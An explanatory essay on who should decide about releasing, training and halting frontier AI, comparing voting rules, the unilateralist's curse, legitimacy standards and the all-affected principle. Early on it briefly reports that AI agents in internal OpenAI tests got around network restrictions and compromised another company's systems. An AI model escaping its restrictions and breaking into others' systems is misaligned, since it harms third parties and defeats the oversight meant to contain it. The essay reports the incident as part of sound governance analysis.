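# Multilateral and unilateral governance of advanced AI: deciding for many parties without unanimous consent

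## What does it mean to decide for many parties without everyone's consent?

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and these systems affect people with no tie to those companies or their host countries. Control over a system is unilateral when one developer or one state can make a decision without anyone else's agreement. A decision is multilateral when its rules give several independent parties a formal part in it. Such rules need not give every party a veto, the power to block a decision alone, and many of them let a decision stand even when some parties oppose it.

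On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

That decision affects many people. Customers get a better tool. Skilled attackers and defenders might now more quickly probe the software that hospitals, banks and water utilities everywhere run, and the programmers who maintain it have more to patch. Rival developers feel pressure to match the release, and the model may do part of some workers' jobs. Harm can also occur before a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal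 training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Far fewer people have a formal say. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. The United States government also has a role, though on paper developers' participation is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

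The government may have gone further in practice. OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 release with a limited preview at the government's request. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating who could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and the government had still not published the framework's text.

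Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes a general pattern in which a small number of private companies largely decide what AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, while states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. A hospital in Kenya has no formal part in the decisions of either group.

### The decisions at issue

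Releasing a model is the most visible decision developers make for other people, but earlier decisions also affect them. One is the decision to start a large training run, which can create danger before release. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Developers also write the model's rules of conduct. Anthropic, another leading developer, publishes a long "constitution" for its Claude models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that publication shows people what the company chose but gives them no authority over the choice.

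Halting is a separate decision, which can mean stopping a training run, switching off agents already at work, or holding back a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 according to Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Someone also decides who shares in the benefits: who gets access, at what price, and where the profits go. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) objects that corporate projects offer little guarantee of broad sharing, and that national projects would have one country make decisions that could affect all of humanity.

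Some of these decisions are easier to undo than others. A company can lift a pause or rewrite a rule of conduct within weeks, but nobody can recall a model once outsiders have downloaded copies. A group might therefore sensibly require more votes to publish a model than to amend its rules of conduct.

### Who can pass and who can block

Imagine five parties, A to E, with one vote each. A has built a model and proposes to release it.

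| Rule | Who can pass the proposal | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One decider (A) | A alone | A alone; the other four together cannot |
| Simple majority (more than half) | Any three | Any three |
| Qualified majority (here two thirds) | Any four | Any two |
| Consensus (no member present formally objects) | Any proposer, if the others stay silent | Any one party that is present and objects |
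| Unanimity (every member votes in favour) | All five together | Any one party, even by abstaining |

In the majority rows, if a proposal needs q votes out of n, the smallest group that can stop it, called the blocking minority, has n − q + 1 members. Two thirds of five is 3.33, which rounds up to four, so two parties can block. A four-fifths rule would also require four votes, so in small groups the number of votes required matters more than the fraction. The result also depends on whether the fraction applies to all parties or only to votes cast. If it applies only to votes cast and E abstains, two thirds of four is 2.67, so three votes are enough.

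Consensus and unanimity both let one determined party block any decision, but consensus requires only that no party objects, while unanimity requires every party's open support. A government that dislikes a proposal but does not want to be blamed for blocking it can therefore let it pass under consensus by staying silent.

Unequal votes can give one party a veto that the rules don't state. For example, if A has three votes and B, C, D and E have one each, a simple majority is four of the seven votes. A then needs one partner to win, and the other four can also win without A. If the threshold rises to two thirds, which means five votes, the other four can no longer pass anything without A. A double majority, which requires a proposal to win two separate counts, can have a similar effect. If D and E hold most of the five parties' population, A, B and C can win the count of states but lose the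 count of people.

Much of frontier AI runs on a looser rule than any in the table. Suppose each of the five can build the same model. Any one of them can then release it, and keeping it off the world's computers takes restraint from all five. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about speed: each company can slow its own work, and none can slow the others. A halt across the whole field therefore needs something like unanimity, although nobody ever adopted that rule. (How often each rule produces a bad decision is a separate calculation, which depends on how well the parties judge.)

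### What happens when the vote fails

Every voting rule has a default, which is what happens if a proposal does not get enough votes. If A, B and C want to release the model and D and E want to stop it, neither side has the four votes that the two-thirds rule requires. If the motion is to release the model, it fails, and a minority of two has stopped the release. If the motion is to stop the release, it also fails, and the model is released. The wording of the motion therefore changes the outcome, even though the parties, their opinions and the threshold stay the same.

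With all five voting, a simple majority gives the same outcome whether the motion is to proceed or to stop. The default matters more as the threshold rises, and under unanimity it stands unless every party agrees to change it. A veto is therefore a power to keep the default in place. One cautious party can hold up a release if going ahead requires unanimous agreement, and one reckless party can keep a training run going over the others' objections if stopping requires it.

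The American order of June 2026 leaves release as the default, because a developer who hears nothing from the government may proceed. A licensing law would reverse that default. A milder change would be to let permission to train expire after some months unless enough parties renew it. Those who want to continue would then have to gather support, instead of those who want to stop.

### Voice, vote, veto and review

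Suppose E is a small state with no AI laboratory. E has a voice if the others must hear it before they decide, though they may then ignore it. If E has a vote, its choice is counted, but it can still be outvoted. A veto lets E block a proposal but not get one adopted. Under review, the others decide without E, and a body on which E sits then examines what they did.

A reviewer who can overturn a decision has something close to a veto, while one who can only publish a report has just a better-informed voice. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes multilateral review of how major AI governance decisions are made, with supervisory rights for affected parties. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition, such reviewers would have "control" only if they could prevent or interrupt an action while that could still change the outcome. They judge that the outside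 evaluators of frontier models can examine the models and give warnings but lack this power.

Deciders often promise to take everyone's interests into account. This is much weaker than promising to get everyone's consent, though the two are easily confused. The other parties can take E's interest into account by estimating what the release would mean for E and giving that some weight. But only E can give E's consent, and it means little unless E could have refused.

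The Gates Foundation gave about $100 million for AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant and maternal mortality rose, and some critics argue that the well-paid AIDS posts drew doctors and other health workers away from primary care. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) reports the case from Saunders-Hastings and Reich, who hold that the foundation should have given the people it served some influence even if every effect had been good.

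Consent can also be misleading. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, point out that a weak state hardly joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily when staying out would seriously harm it. The rules may still neglect its interests even though it has signed.

### Why the losing side might go along

If D and E can lose a vote, they need some reason besides fear to accept the result. That reason is usually called legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane define legitimacy as the right to rule. A legitimate institution is justified in making its rules, and the people under those rules have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. This is separate from whether people believe the institution is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane also argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just,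 because people disagree about what justice requires, and anyone who supported only fully just institutions would have none to support.

They reject three simpler tests of legitimacy. The first is the consent of states. Many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". The second test, the consent of democratic states, is better, and they presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. But they don't consider it enough, because democracies tend to neglect foreigners. The third is worldwide democracy, which would need a global public and institutions that do not exist.

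Their own standard requires more than the continuing consent of democratic, rights-respecting states. The institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. Its conduct must match its declared procedures and goals. They cite the United Nations Oil-for-Food Program as a failure of this kind, because more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. Finally, the institution must give outsiders enough information to judge whether it meets these requirements, justify its controversial policies in public, and stay open to revision, including revision of who may hold it to account. The more of the tests of injustice, benefit and integrity an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its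 claim.

Buchanan and Keohane had bodies like the Security Council in mind, so their standard fits a company or a single government only loosely. Its requirement to supply information carries over best. They treat persistent refusal to do so as grounds for presuming an institution illegitimate, though secrecy can sometimes be justified. The American framework relies on classified tests of cyber capability, and there the secrecy is easy to defend. Leaving the framework itself unpublished is harder to justify, because the big companies had read it and open-source developers had mostly not seen it, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

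### Everyone affected should have a say, but who is that?

Another common test of legitimacy is who took part. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace this to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all alike needs the approval of all. The modern principle requires less, since people can have influence over a decision without having to approve it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains the intuition that people without a say are likely to live under forces over which they have little or no control. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to systems that shape access to loans and university places.

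Fung and Gray illustrate this kind of decision with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Texas does not object. Some regions benefit, but others get worse storms, and the people who lose have no democratic way to be heard. Similarly, one actor can release an AI model with permission or indifference at home and affect people abroad. Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that national borders used to be a tolerable guide to who should vote on what because people mostly affected their neighbours. Borders are a poorer guide once people routinely affect others far away.

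The all-affected principle has no obvious limit. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether it covers people whom a decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects. Nobody knows beforehand what effects a frontier model will actually have, and it could possibly affect almost everyone alive. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* concludes that Goodin's very wide reading is the only coherent one, and that on this reading the principle can no longer serve its original purpose of determining who belongs in which vote. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its best-known modern wording, illustrated the problem early on by quoting a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that the friend's people should take part in United States elections.

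One fix, proposed by Angell and Huseby, is to weight influence by how much a person has at stake. For AI, someone would then have to compare a translator's lost income with a hospital's exposure to attack, and whoever made that comparison would hold much of the power. The philosopher Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, doubts that votes protect people well, because a minority may lack the numbers and voters in a worldwide poll may lack the information to defend themselves. Stilz adds that outsiders' influence can undermine a group's right to govern itself, and that some groups, including corporations, can govern themselves legitimately without being democratic. This is a fair defence of how a company treats its own members, but a weaker defence of how it treats strangers affected by its product.

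*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* also rejects the step from affected interests to global democracy, arguing that countries do not yet depend on one another deeply enough. That claim is partly factual, and advanced AI could make it false.

The principle is easier to defend in a more modest role. Fung and Gray suggest using it as a tripwire. When a decision damages people's important interests and they have no influence over it, the situation should be investigated, and the remedy may be a hearing, a seat, or a duty on the decider to examine the effects. Buchanan and Keohane likewise do not require, for now, that everyone affected take part in judging an institution. The Kenyan hospital meets both of Fung and Gray's conditions. It has a strong claim that someone should have to answer for what a release does to its systems, but a much weaker claim to a veto over Astra.

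## Why not let one party decide, or require everyone to agree?

A project could need anywhere from one yes vote, which lets any capable party act alone, to a yes from every party. If one yes is enough, harmful projects go ahead because somebody overrates them. Requiring everyone to agree lets anyone who underrates a good project block it. Fairly simple arithmetic gives the frequency of each mistake, and the best number of votes to require then depends on how bad each mistake is.

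### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases where several parties, all of whom care only about the common good, could each carry out a project that affects everyone. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and sprays, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree. That country acted because it had the most favourable of the twenty estimates, which is also the one most likely to be too high, so this can happen even if no country is selfish or careless.

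In one model, a project has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N parties estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one party wrongly approves a harmful project, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one party approves it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which rises towards certainty as N grows. The group therefore acts too often, even though each party is as likely to underestimate the project's value as to overestimate it.

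The mistake is worst when nobody can undo it. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, as many others could have done, and the rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Other cases are harder to judge. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which four governments had apparently each decided to keep secret. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

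Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. If bidders each estimate what an oil field is worth and the highest bid wins, the winner probably guessed too high and so pays too much. A careful bidder corrects for this by asking what the field is likely to be worth if everyone else valued it less. The same statistics apply to the parties in Bostrom and colleagues' model, even though they want what is best for everyone rather than private gain.

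Giving every party a veto produces the same curse in reverse, because the party with the most pessimistic estimate then decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who would have been released from the underworld if everything in the world had wept for him. He stayed there because one giantess refused.

### Five parties judge one project

The figures below are new calculations based on that model's assumptions. Each of the five parties, A to E, estimates a project's value with an error that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the true value is −1, a party wrongly approves the project when its error exceeds +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. If the true value is +1, each party correctly approves it 84.1% of the time. The last column assumes that good and harmful projects are equally common, and that a wrong refusal causes a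 loss of 1 and a wrong launch a loss of 10.

| Yes votes needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead | Average loss per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (any party can act) | 57.8% | 99.99% | 2.89 |
| Two | 18.1% | 99.7% | 0.91 |
| Three (simple majority) | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.17 |
| Four | 0.28% | 81.9% | 0.10 |
| Five (unanimity) | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.29 |

Requiring a simple majority, rather than letting any party act alone, prevents about 95% of the harmful launches and blocks only 3% of the good ones. Requiring unanimity prevents nearly all the remaining harmful launches but blocks more than half of the good ones.

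Letting one named party decide falls between these rules. If only A can launch, a harmful project goes ahead 15.9% of the time and a good one 84.1%. This is far safer than letting any one of the five act, but a majority vote would stop more harmful projects and approve more good ones. Frontier AI is closer to the table's first row, because several developers can release similar models.

### Three ways to hold back

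Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a party that could act or block alone should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group as a whole no longer acts or blocks too often. They describe three ways to do this.

The most direct approach is collective deliberation, in which the parties share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. If A to E pool their estimates and follow the average, a harmful project goes ahead only 1.3% of the time and a good one 98.7%, which beats a majority vote on both counts. But the parties may not know who else could act, and people often still disagree after a full briefing. The dispute can also be about whether to share information at all. A laboratory that has found a new way to break into computers can't consult widely about whether to publish it without revealing part of it.

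Another way, which Bostrom and colleagues call meta-rationality, requires no communication. Each party assumes that its own estimate is the most optimistic in the group and works out what the project is probably worth in that case. In practice, this means that each party needs a higher estimate before it acts. In their model, the best cut-off is 0.54 with two parties and 1 with four. If A to E all adopted a cut-off of 1, any of them could still act alone, but a harmful project would go ahead 10.9% of the time instead of 57.8%. A good project would still go ahead 96.9% of the time.

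People are not good at this correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses laboratory bidding experiments by Holt and Sherman. In the design where people are tempted to overpay, the average bid was 3.78, while fully rational bidders would have offered about 3.00. In a design where people needed to correct upwards, they bid 0.74 when they should have bid about 1.00. The sums were small and the problems simple, whereas an AI developer would also have to estimate how many rivals could make the same release and how noisy everyone's safety tests are.

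The third way is moral deference. A party keeps its own opinion but follows a group rule when it acts, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, helps because it brings the group's error rate back down to that of one judge. Under more sensible rules, a party might follow existing laws and customs, abide by a majority vote among those able to act, or, where no vote is possible, act only if it expects that such a vote would pass. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

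Following national law doesn't solve the unilateralist's curse for technologies that cross borders. The country with the most favourable opinion of a project is the one most likely to permit it, so the curse applies to countries as well as individuals.

A vote also requires a list of voters. The parties able to launch a project are easy to identify, but they are a biased sample, because others may have decided years ago that the project was a bad idea and never built the means. This applies to frontier AI, since a company that thought such systems too dangerous to build would not be among the five. Including outsiders would correct the bias, but they may lack information that nobody can safely give them. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding a party that intends to go ahead whatever the result, since it would influence the others' decisions without giving up anything itself.

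### How stakes change the threshold

In the table, four votes out of five is the best rule when a wrong launch is ten times as costly as a wrong refusal. A good project is 5.3 times as likely as a harmful one to get a given party's yes (84.1 divided by 15.9), and a no is equally strong evidence in the other direction. Opposite votes therefore cancel, and what counts is the margin:

- After a vote of three to two, the project is 5.3 times as likely to be good as harmful.
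- After four to one, it is 5.3³, or about 149 times as likely.
- After five to nil, it is 5.3⁵, or about 4,200 times as likely.

Launching on a three-to-two vote therefore makes sense only if a wrong launch is less than 5.3 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. A four-to-one vote is enough up to about 150 times, and unanimity is the best rule only above that. Most decisions don't have stakes that lopsided, but one that risks a global catastrophe might.

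*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists two errors states could make about a proposed treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. If states wrongly refuse to sign and development continues, the listed consequence is human extinction. If a state wrongly halts, it gives up economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that stay outside the treaty.

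If a wrong launch could cause extinction, it could easily be more than 4,200 times as bad as wrongly holding back. Beyond that ratio, even a unanimous yes from five judges of this quality is too little evidence, so the best rule is not to launch. Better tests, or a smaller version of the project whose failure the world could survive, would help more than giving more parties a veto. The calculation also depends on how common harmful projects are. If only one in a hundred is harmful, unanimity becomes the best rule only when a wrong launch is about 15,000 times as bad as wrongly holding back. People who disagree about requiring unanimity for an AI release may therefore agree on the stakes but disagree about how common harmful projects are.

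A veto keeps the default in place, so the high threshold should apply to a motion to continue a dangerous project, not to a motion to halt it.

### Shared errors, dishonest votes and unequal information

The table assumes that the five parties err independently, vote honestly and judge equally well. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the best-known argument for majority voting, makes similar assumptions. It shows that a majority of independent judges, each right more often than wrong, becomes more reliable as the number of judges grows. Grofman, Owen and Feld list its conditions in *13 theorems in search of truth*: the judges are independent and equally competent, they choose by simple majority between two options of which one is better, and each option is equally likely beforehand to be the better one.

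Shared errors do the most damage to strict rules. If all five parties made exactly the same error, every row of the table would show 15.9% for harmful projects and 84.1% for good ones, and counting votes would be pointless. In a milder and more realistic case, the parties rely on the same safety test, and one time in ten it makes a harmful model look safe to all of them. Unanimity then lets through about 10% of harmful projects instead of 0.01%, a thousand times as many. Adding a second test with a different design would protect everyone better than adding voters who rely on the first. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the curse paper, notes that majority votes can tolerate some correlation between errors.

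Dishonest votes also do harm. Under unanimity, a party that always votes no blocks every good project. Half of the good projects still pass if four of the five votes are required, and 88% pass under simple majority. A party that always votes yes, perhaps because it will profit from the release, raises harmful launches from 3.1% to 12.1% under simple majority. Under the four-vote rule, they rise only to 1.4%. The four-vote rule therefore works tolerably well with one dishonest party of either kind.

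Even honest people with the same goals may not vote according to their own estimates. Suppose the rule is unanimity, a wrong launch is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, and E's own estimate of the project is negative. E's vote matters only if A, B, C and D have all said yes, and in that case the project is 149 times as likely to be good as harmful, even counting E's doubts. E should therefore vote yes. If the others reason in the same way, their yes votes reveal little about their own estimates, and the protection that the strict threshold was meant to give disappears. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) prove a general version of this for groups with identical preferences. Under a qualified majority rule, voting according to one's own information is rational only if the threshold is the best one available, and sometimes not even then.

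Finally, some parties know more than others. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, find that the best rule gives more weight to better judges. With independent errors and equal stakes, the right weight is the logarithm of a judge's odds of being right. If A is right 95% of the time and each of the four others 70%, A's vote should count about three and a half times as much as each of theirs, and A should lose only when all four disagree with it. But for an AI release, A would probably be the developer, who knows the model best and also gains most from releasing it, so giving its vote extra weight for its knowledge would also give extra weight to its self-interest.

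Self-interest can make matters worse than the curse predicts. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), described as AI that can do every human cognitive task at superhuman speed. The winner takes nearly everything, but a disaster would strike both sides whoever caused it. The harm from a disaster therefore counts equally against deploying and against waiting, so it doesn't affect a rival's choice between them. Both may deploy even when they expect the result to be bad, and a larger possible disaster does not deter them.

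That result depends heavily on assuming that waiting leaves the danger unchanged. If one side's restraint gives the other time to finish its safety work, or persuades it to slow down, the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Which model fits depends on whether each rival still believes the other might hold back.

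### Has acting alone mostly worked out well?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it describes much of ordinary life, because institutions already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, since later stages of drug development exist to catch side effects. Markets need entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless, because society gains from the few that succeed, even though most fail. Armstrong also thinks a single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because countries would negotiate.

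According to Armstrong, institutions give the least protection against very rare disasters, in badly regulated fields and for new technologies, and in 2016 Armstrong named future AI as an example of all three. The malaria researcher can be optimistic because somebody else can stop the drug later, but the release of a downloadable model has no such safeguard. The failed entrepreneur loses mostly their own and their investors' money, while a company whose model helps attackers break into hospitals harms many other people. By Armstrong's reasoning, the case for extra caution depends on how much protection AI institutions actually provide, and it should weaken as they improve.

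A more combative essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, as people who did a great deal of good by acting against prevailing opinion. It argues that people who consider acting alone already face social pressure, loss of funding, lawsuits and sometimes prison, so a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should argue from the specific harm it would do.

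Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. One reply is that these were the wrong voters, since the American public might well have approved. Another is that we remember lone actors who turned out to be right more readily than those who did harm. The 2013 version adds that the successes may all be parts of one large bet on science and innovation that happened to turn out well, in which case they are not separate pieces of evidence.

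The best defence of acting alone is that the unilateralist's curse may have done good. If people were once far too deferential to authority, a bias towards acting alone would have brought them closer to the right balance. This argument applies to AI developers only if something comparable holds them back now. Commercial rivalry pushes them towards release, and the penalties the essay describes fall more on employees who dissent than on companies that launch products. The historical argument therefore supports whistle-blowers better than it supports developers.

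In the comments on the essay, some readers argued that the past is a poor guide once an invention can have global and irreversible effects. Others answered that people in every age have thought their own inventions exceptional. One commenter proposed to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Each party would still form the independent judgement that a vote needs, and would give up only the right to act on it alone.

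Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 paper also contains an objection that is missing from the published article. Conformity helps powerful groups stick together, including ones others would rather see fall apart, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. A vote confined to the five leading AI companies would raise the same worry about concentrated power.

### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

So far the parties have disagreed about facts. They also have different interests, and a project may be good for A and bad for E however well everyone understands it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built their theory of voting rules on this case in *The Calculus of Consent*, published in 1962. (James Buchanan is not the Buchanan who wrote with Keohane on legitimacy.)

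The central chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, considers a person choosing a decision rule before knowing which decisions will come up. That person faces two kinds of cost. External costs, the losses that other people's decisions will impose, fall as the rule requires more people to agree. They reach zero under unanimity, because nobody has to accept a decision that harms them. Decision costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement, rise with the number who must agree, very steeply near unanimity. The best rule for that person minimizes the sum of the two.

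The external costs are highest when any single member can act for the group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order road repairs at public expense. Each resident orders too many, because everyone else pays most of the bill. They note that the average taxpayer would pay less if one commissioner made all the road decisions instead. Similarly, in the five-party calculation, 57.8% of harmful projects go ahead when anyone can act, compared with 15.9% when only A can.

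Their theory implies that different kinds of decisions should have different thresholds, and that decisions that could take away someone's property or basic rights should require near-unanimity. It also implies that simple majority has no special standing, since neither cost changes suddenly at one half.

Delay and bargaining can also change which threshold is best in the five-party table. If a wrong launch is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, moving from three votes to four reduces the average loss per project by about 0.07, counting a wrong refusal as a loss of 1. If the delay and bargaining needed to win the fourth vote cause a greater loss than this, simple majority becomes the better rule. A group that decides slowly may therefore need a lower threshold than one that decides quickly.

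The theory assumes that people choosing a rule don't know which side they will usually be on, which gives them a reason to choose one that is fair to everybody. This assumption is weak for AI, because the United States and a country without an AI industry know which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock admit that a dominant group would never, on economic grounds alone, agree to equal participation, and that their analysis applies poorly to societies with lasting, unequal blocs. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, questions whether the two costs can be added on a single scale. Five governments, for example, would have trouble agreeing how many months of delay are worth one avoided cyberattack.

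### Hold-outs and side payments

Decision costs rise so steeply near unanimity because of hold-outs. When a project needs everyone's consent, each party can demand most of the gains in return for its own, which the others can't get elsewhere. The more stubborn a party appears, the more it is likely to get. Another chapter of the book, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, shows how requiring less than unanimity helps, using the example of towns where the permitted use of a plot can be changed unless 20% of the nearby owners protest. An owner there who holds out for a large payment risks getting nothing, because the others may agree without them.

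Side payments are the useful part of this bargaining. Suppose a release is worth 60 to A and 20 each to B and C, but costs D 10 and E 30. A, B and C gain 100 in total, so under unanimity they can pay D and E the 40 they lose and still be 60 better off. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that, if bargaining cost nothing, unanimous consent would be the natural test of whether a project is worthwhile, since the winners from any project with a real surplus could buy everyone else's agreement.

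But when everyone must agree, one party can hold out for more than its losses. In this example, E needs 30 to break even but can demand as much as 90, which includes the whole surplus. If four votes are enough, A, B and C can pay D 10 and go ahead without E's consent. E then loses 30 and receives no compensation, though the project and its total value are the same. A lower threshold thus prevents extortion but also removes the guarantee that losers get paid, unless the rules grant compensation separately.

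Who pays whom depends on what each party is allowed to do before they bargain. In Buchanan and Tullock's example of a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood, the residents help pay for equipment to clean the smoke. Buchanan and Tullock consider this a fair bargain because it leaves both sides better off. Similarly, a hospital abroad would have to pay developers to hold back if they were free to release whatever they liked, but developers would have to pay the hospital if they needed its permission.

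Payments can also make a race less intense. In Tan's model, sharing enough of the winner's prize with the loser removes the pressure to deploy early. But no payment can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them, so payments suit disputes about jobs, profits and access better than disputes about extinction risk.

### The case for simple majority

Unlike Buchanan and Tullock, Rae gives simple majority a special standing. Rae imagines a committee member who doesn't know what proposals will come up and wants to avoid supporting proposals that fail or opposing ones that pass. The member assumes that everyone votes independently, that each is as likely to vote yes as no, and that every issue matters equally. Rae concludes that simple majority minimizes the combined chance of these two outcomes, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proves that no other threshold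 does as well.

Rae calculates that in a committee of five, each member gets their way 11/16 of the time, or about 69%, under simple majority. On the same assumptions, the figure is 62.5% if a proposal needs two votes or four, and 53% if it needs one vote or all five. When all five must agree, each member can veto any proposal but gets their way only slightly more than half the time, because the other four have vetoes too.

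The result depends on its assumptions. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, show that when members' preferences are correlated, other rules can be better for everyone. Members may also form blocs. By Rae's count, if three of the five members agree to vote together, they can raise their own success rate to 12/16 at the expense of the other two. Most importantly, the theorem treats every disappointment as equally bad, which is reasonable for choosing a chairperson but poorly suited to deciding on an irreversible release.

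Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, drops that assumption for geoengineering, which is so cheap that one country could do it for everybody. He supposes that imposing it on a country that doesn't want it is much worse than denying it to one that does. He finds that a suitable supermajority rule then produces the best result for the group, though he stresses that this holds only under very strong assumptions. A simple majority would not be enough if, for example, unwanted cooling did 10 units of harm to a country and denied cooling did 1. Four countries in favour would gain 4 units in total and one against would lose 10, so the group should not go ahead. The yes votes would have to outnumber the no votes by more than ten to one, which among five countries means all five.

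In the earlier table, four votes were enough at stakes of ten to one. The difference arises because a no vote can be evidence of different things. When the parties share an interest and disagree about facts, E's no is evidence that all five may be making a mistake, and four opposing judgements can outweigh it. When their interests differ, E's no is a sign of a loss that E will really suffer, and the others' votes do not reduce that loss. A vote on releasing an AI model is likely to involve both. E may doubt the safety tests, or may run hospitals on old software that the model could help attackers break into. The other parties can ask E why it objects, but if they offer compensation, E has a reason to exaggerate the loss.

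## What speaks for leaving control with one developer or one state?

The case for leaving control with one company or one state starts from the time limits, secrets and enemies that the five-party calculation left out. In that calculation, a majority vote stopped more harmful projects than a single decider did, and also approved more good ones. Alexander Hamilton made a general case for a single decider in 1788, in *The Federalist* No. 70, which defends having one American president instead of a council. He argued that one person acts faster and more secretly than a group, and that the public then knows whom to blame.

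### Speed, secrecy and blame

A single developer can act faster than an international body. If an AI agent starts breaking into other companies' computers on a Friday night, its developer can switch it off before any council can meet. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts slow political institutions with the rapid progress of AI. Amodei writes that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI companies. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025. Stokel-Walker reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that the first chance to give them more power comes in 2027 or 2028.

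That is a good reason to let one party stop a system, but a weaker reason to let one party launch it. Several parties could each hold an emergency stop, while continuing would still require a vote. Amodei also does not conclude that companies should decide alone. He wants the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

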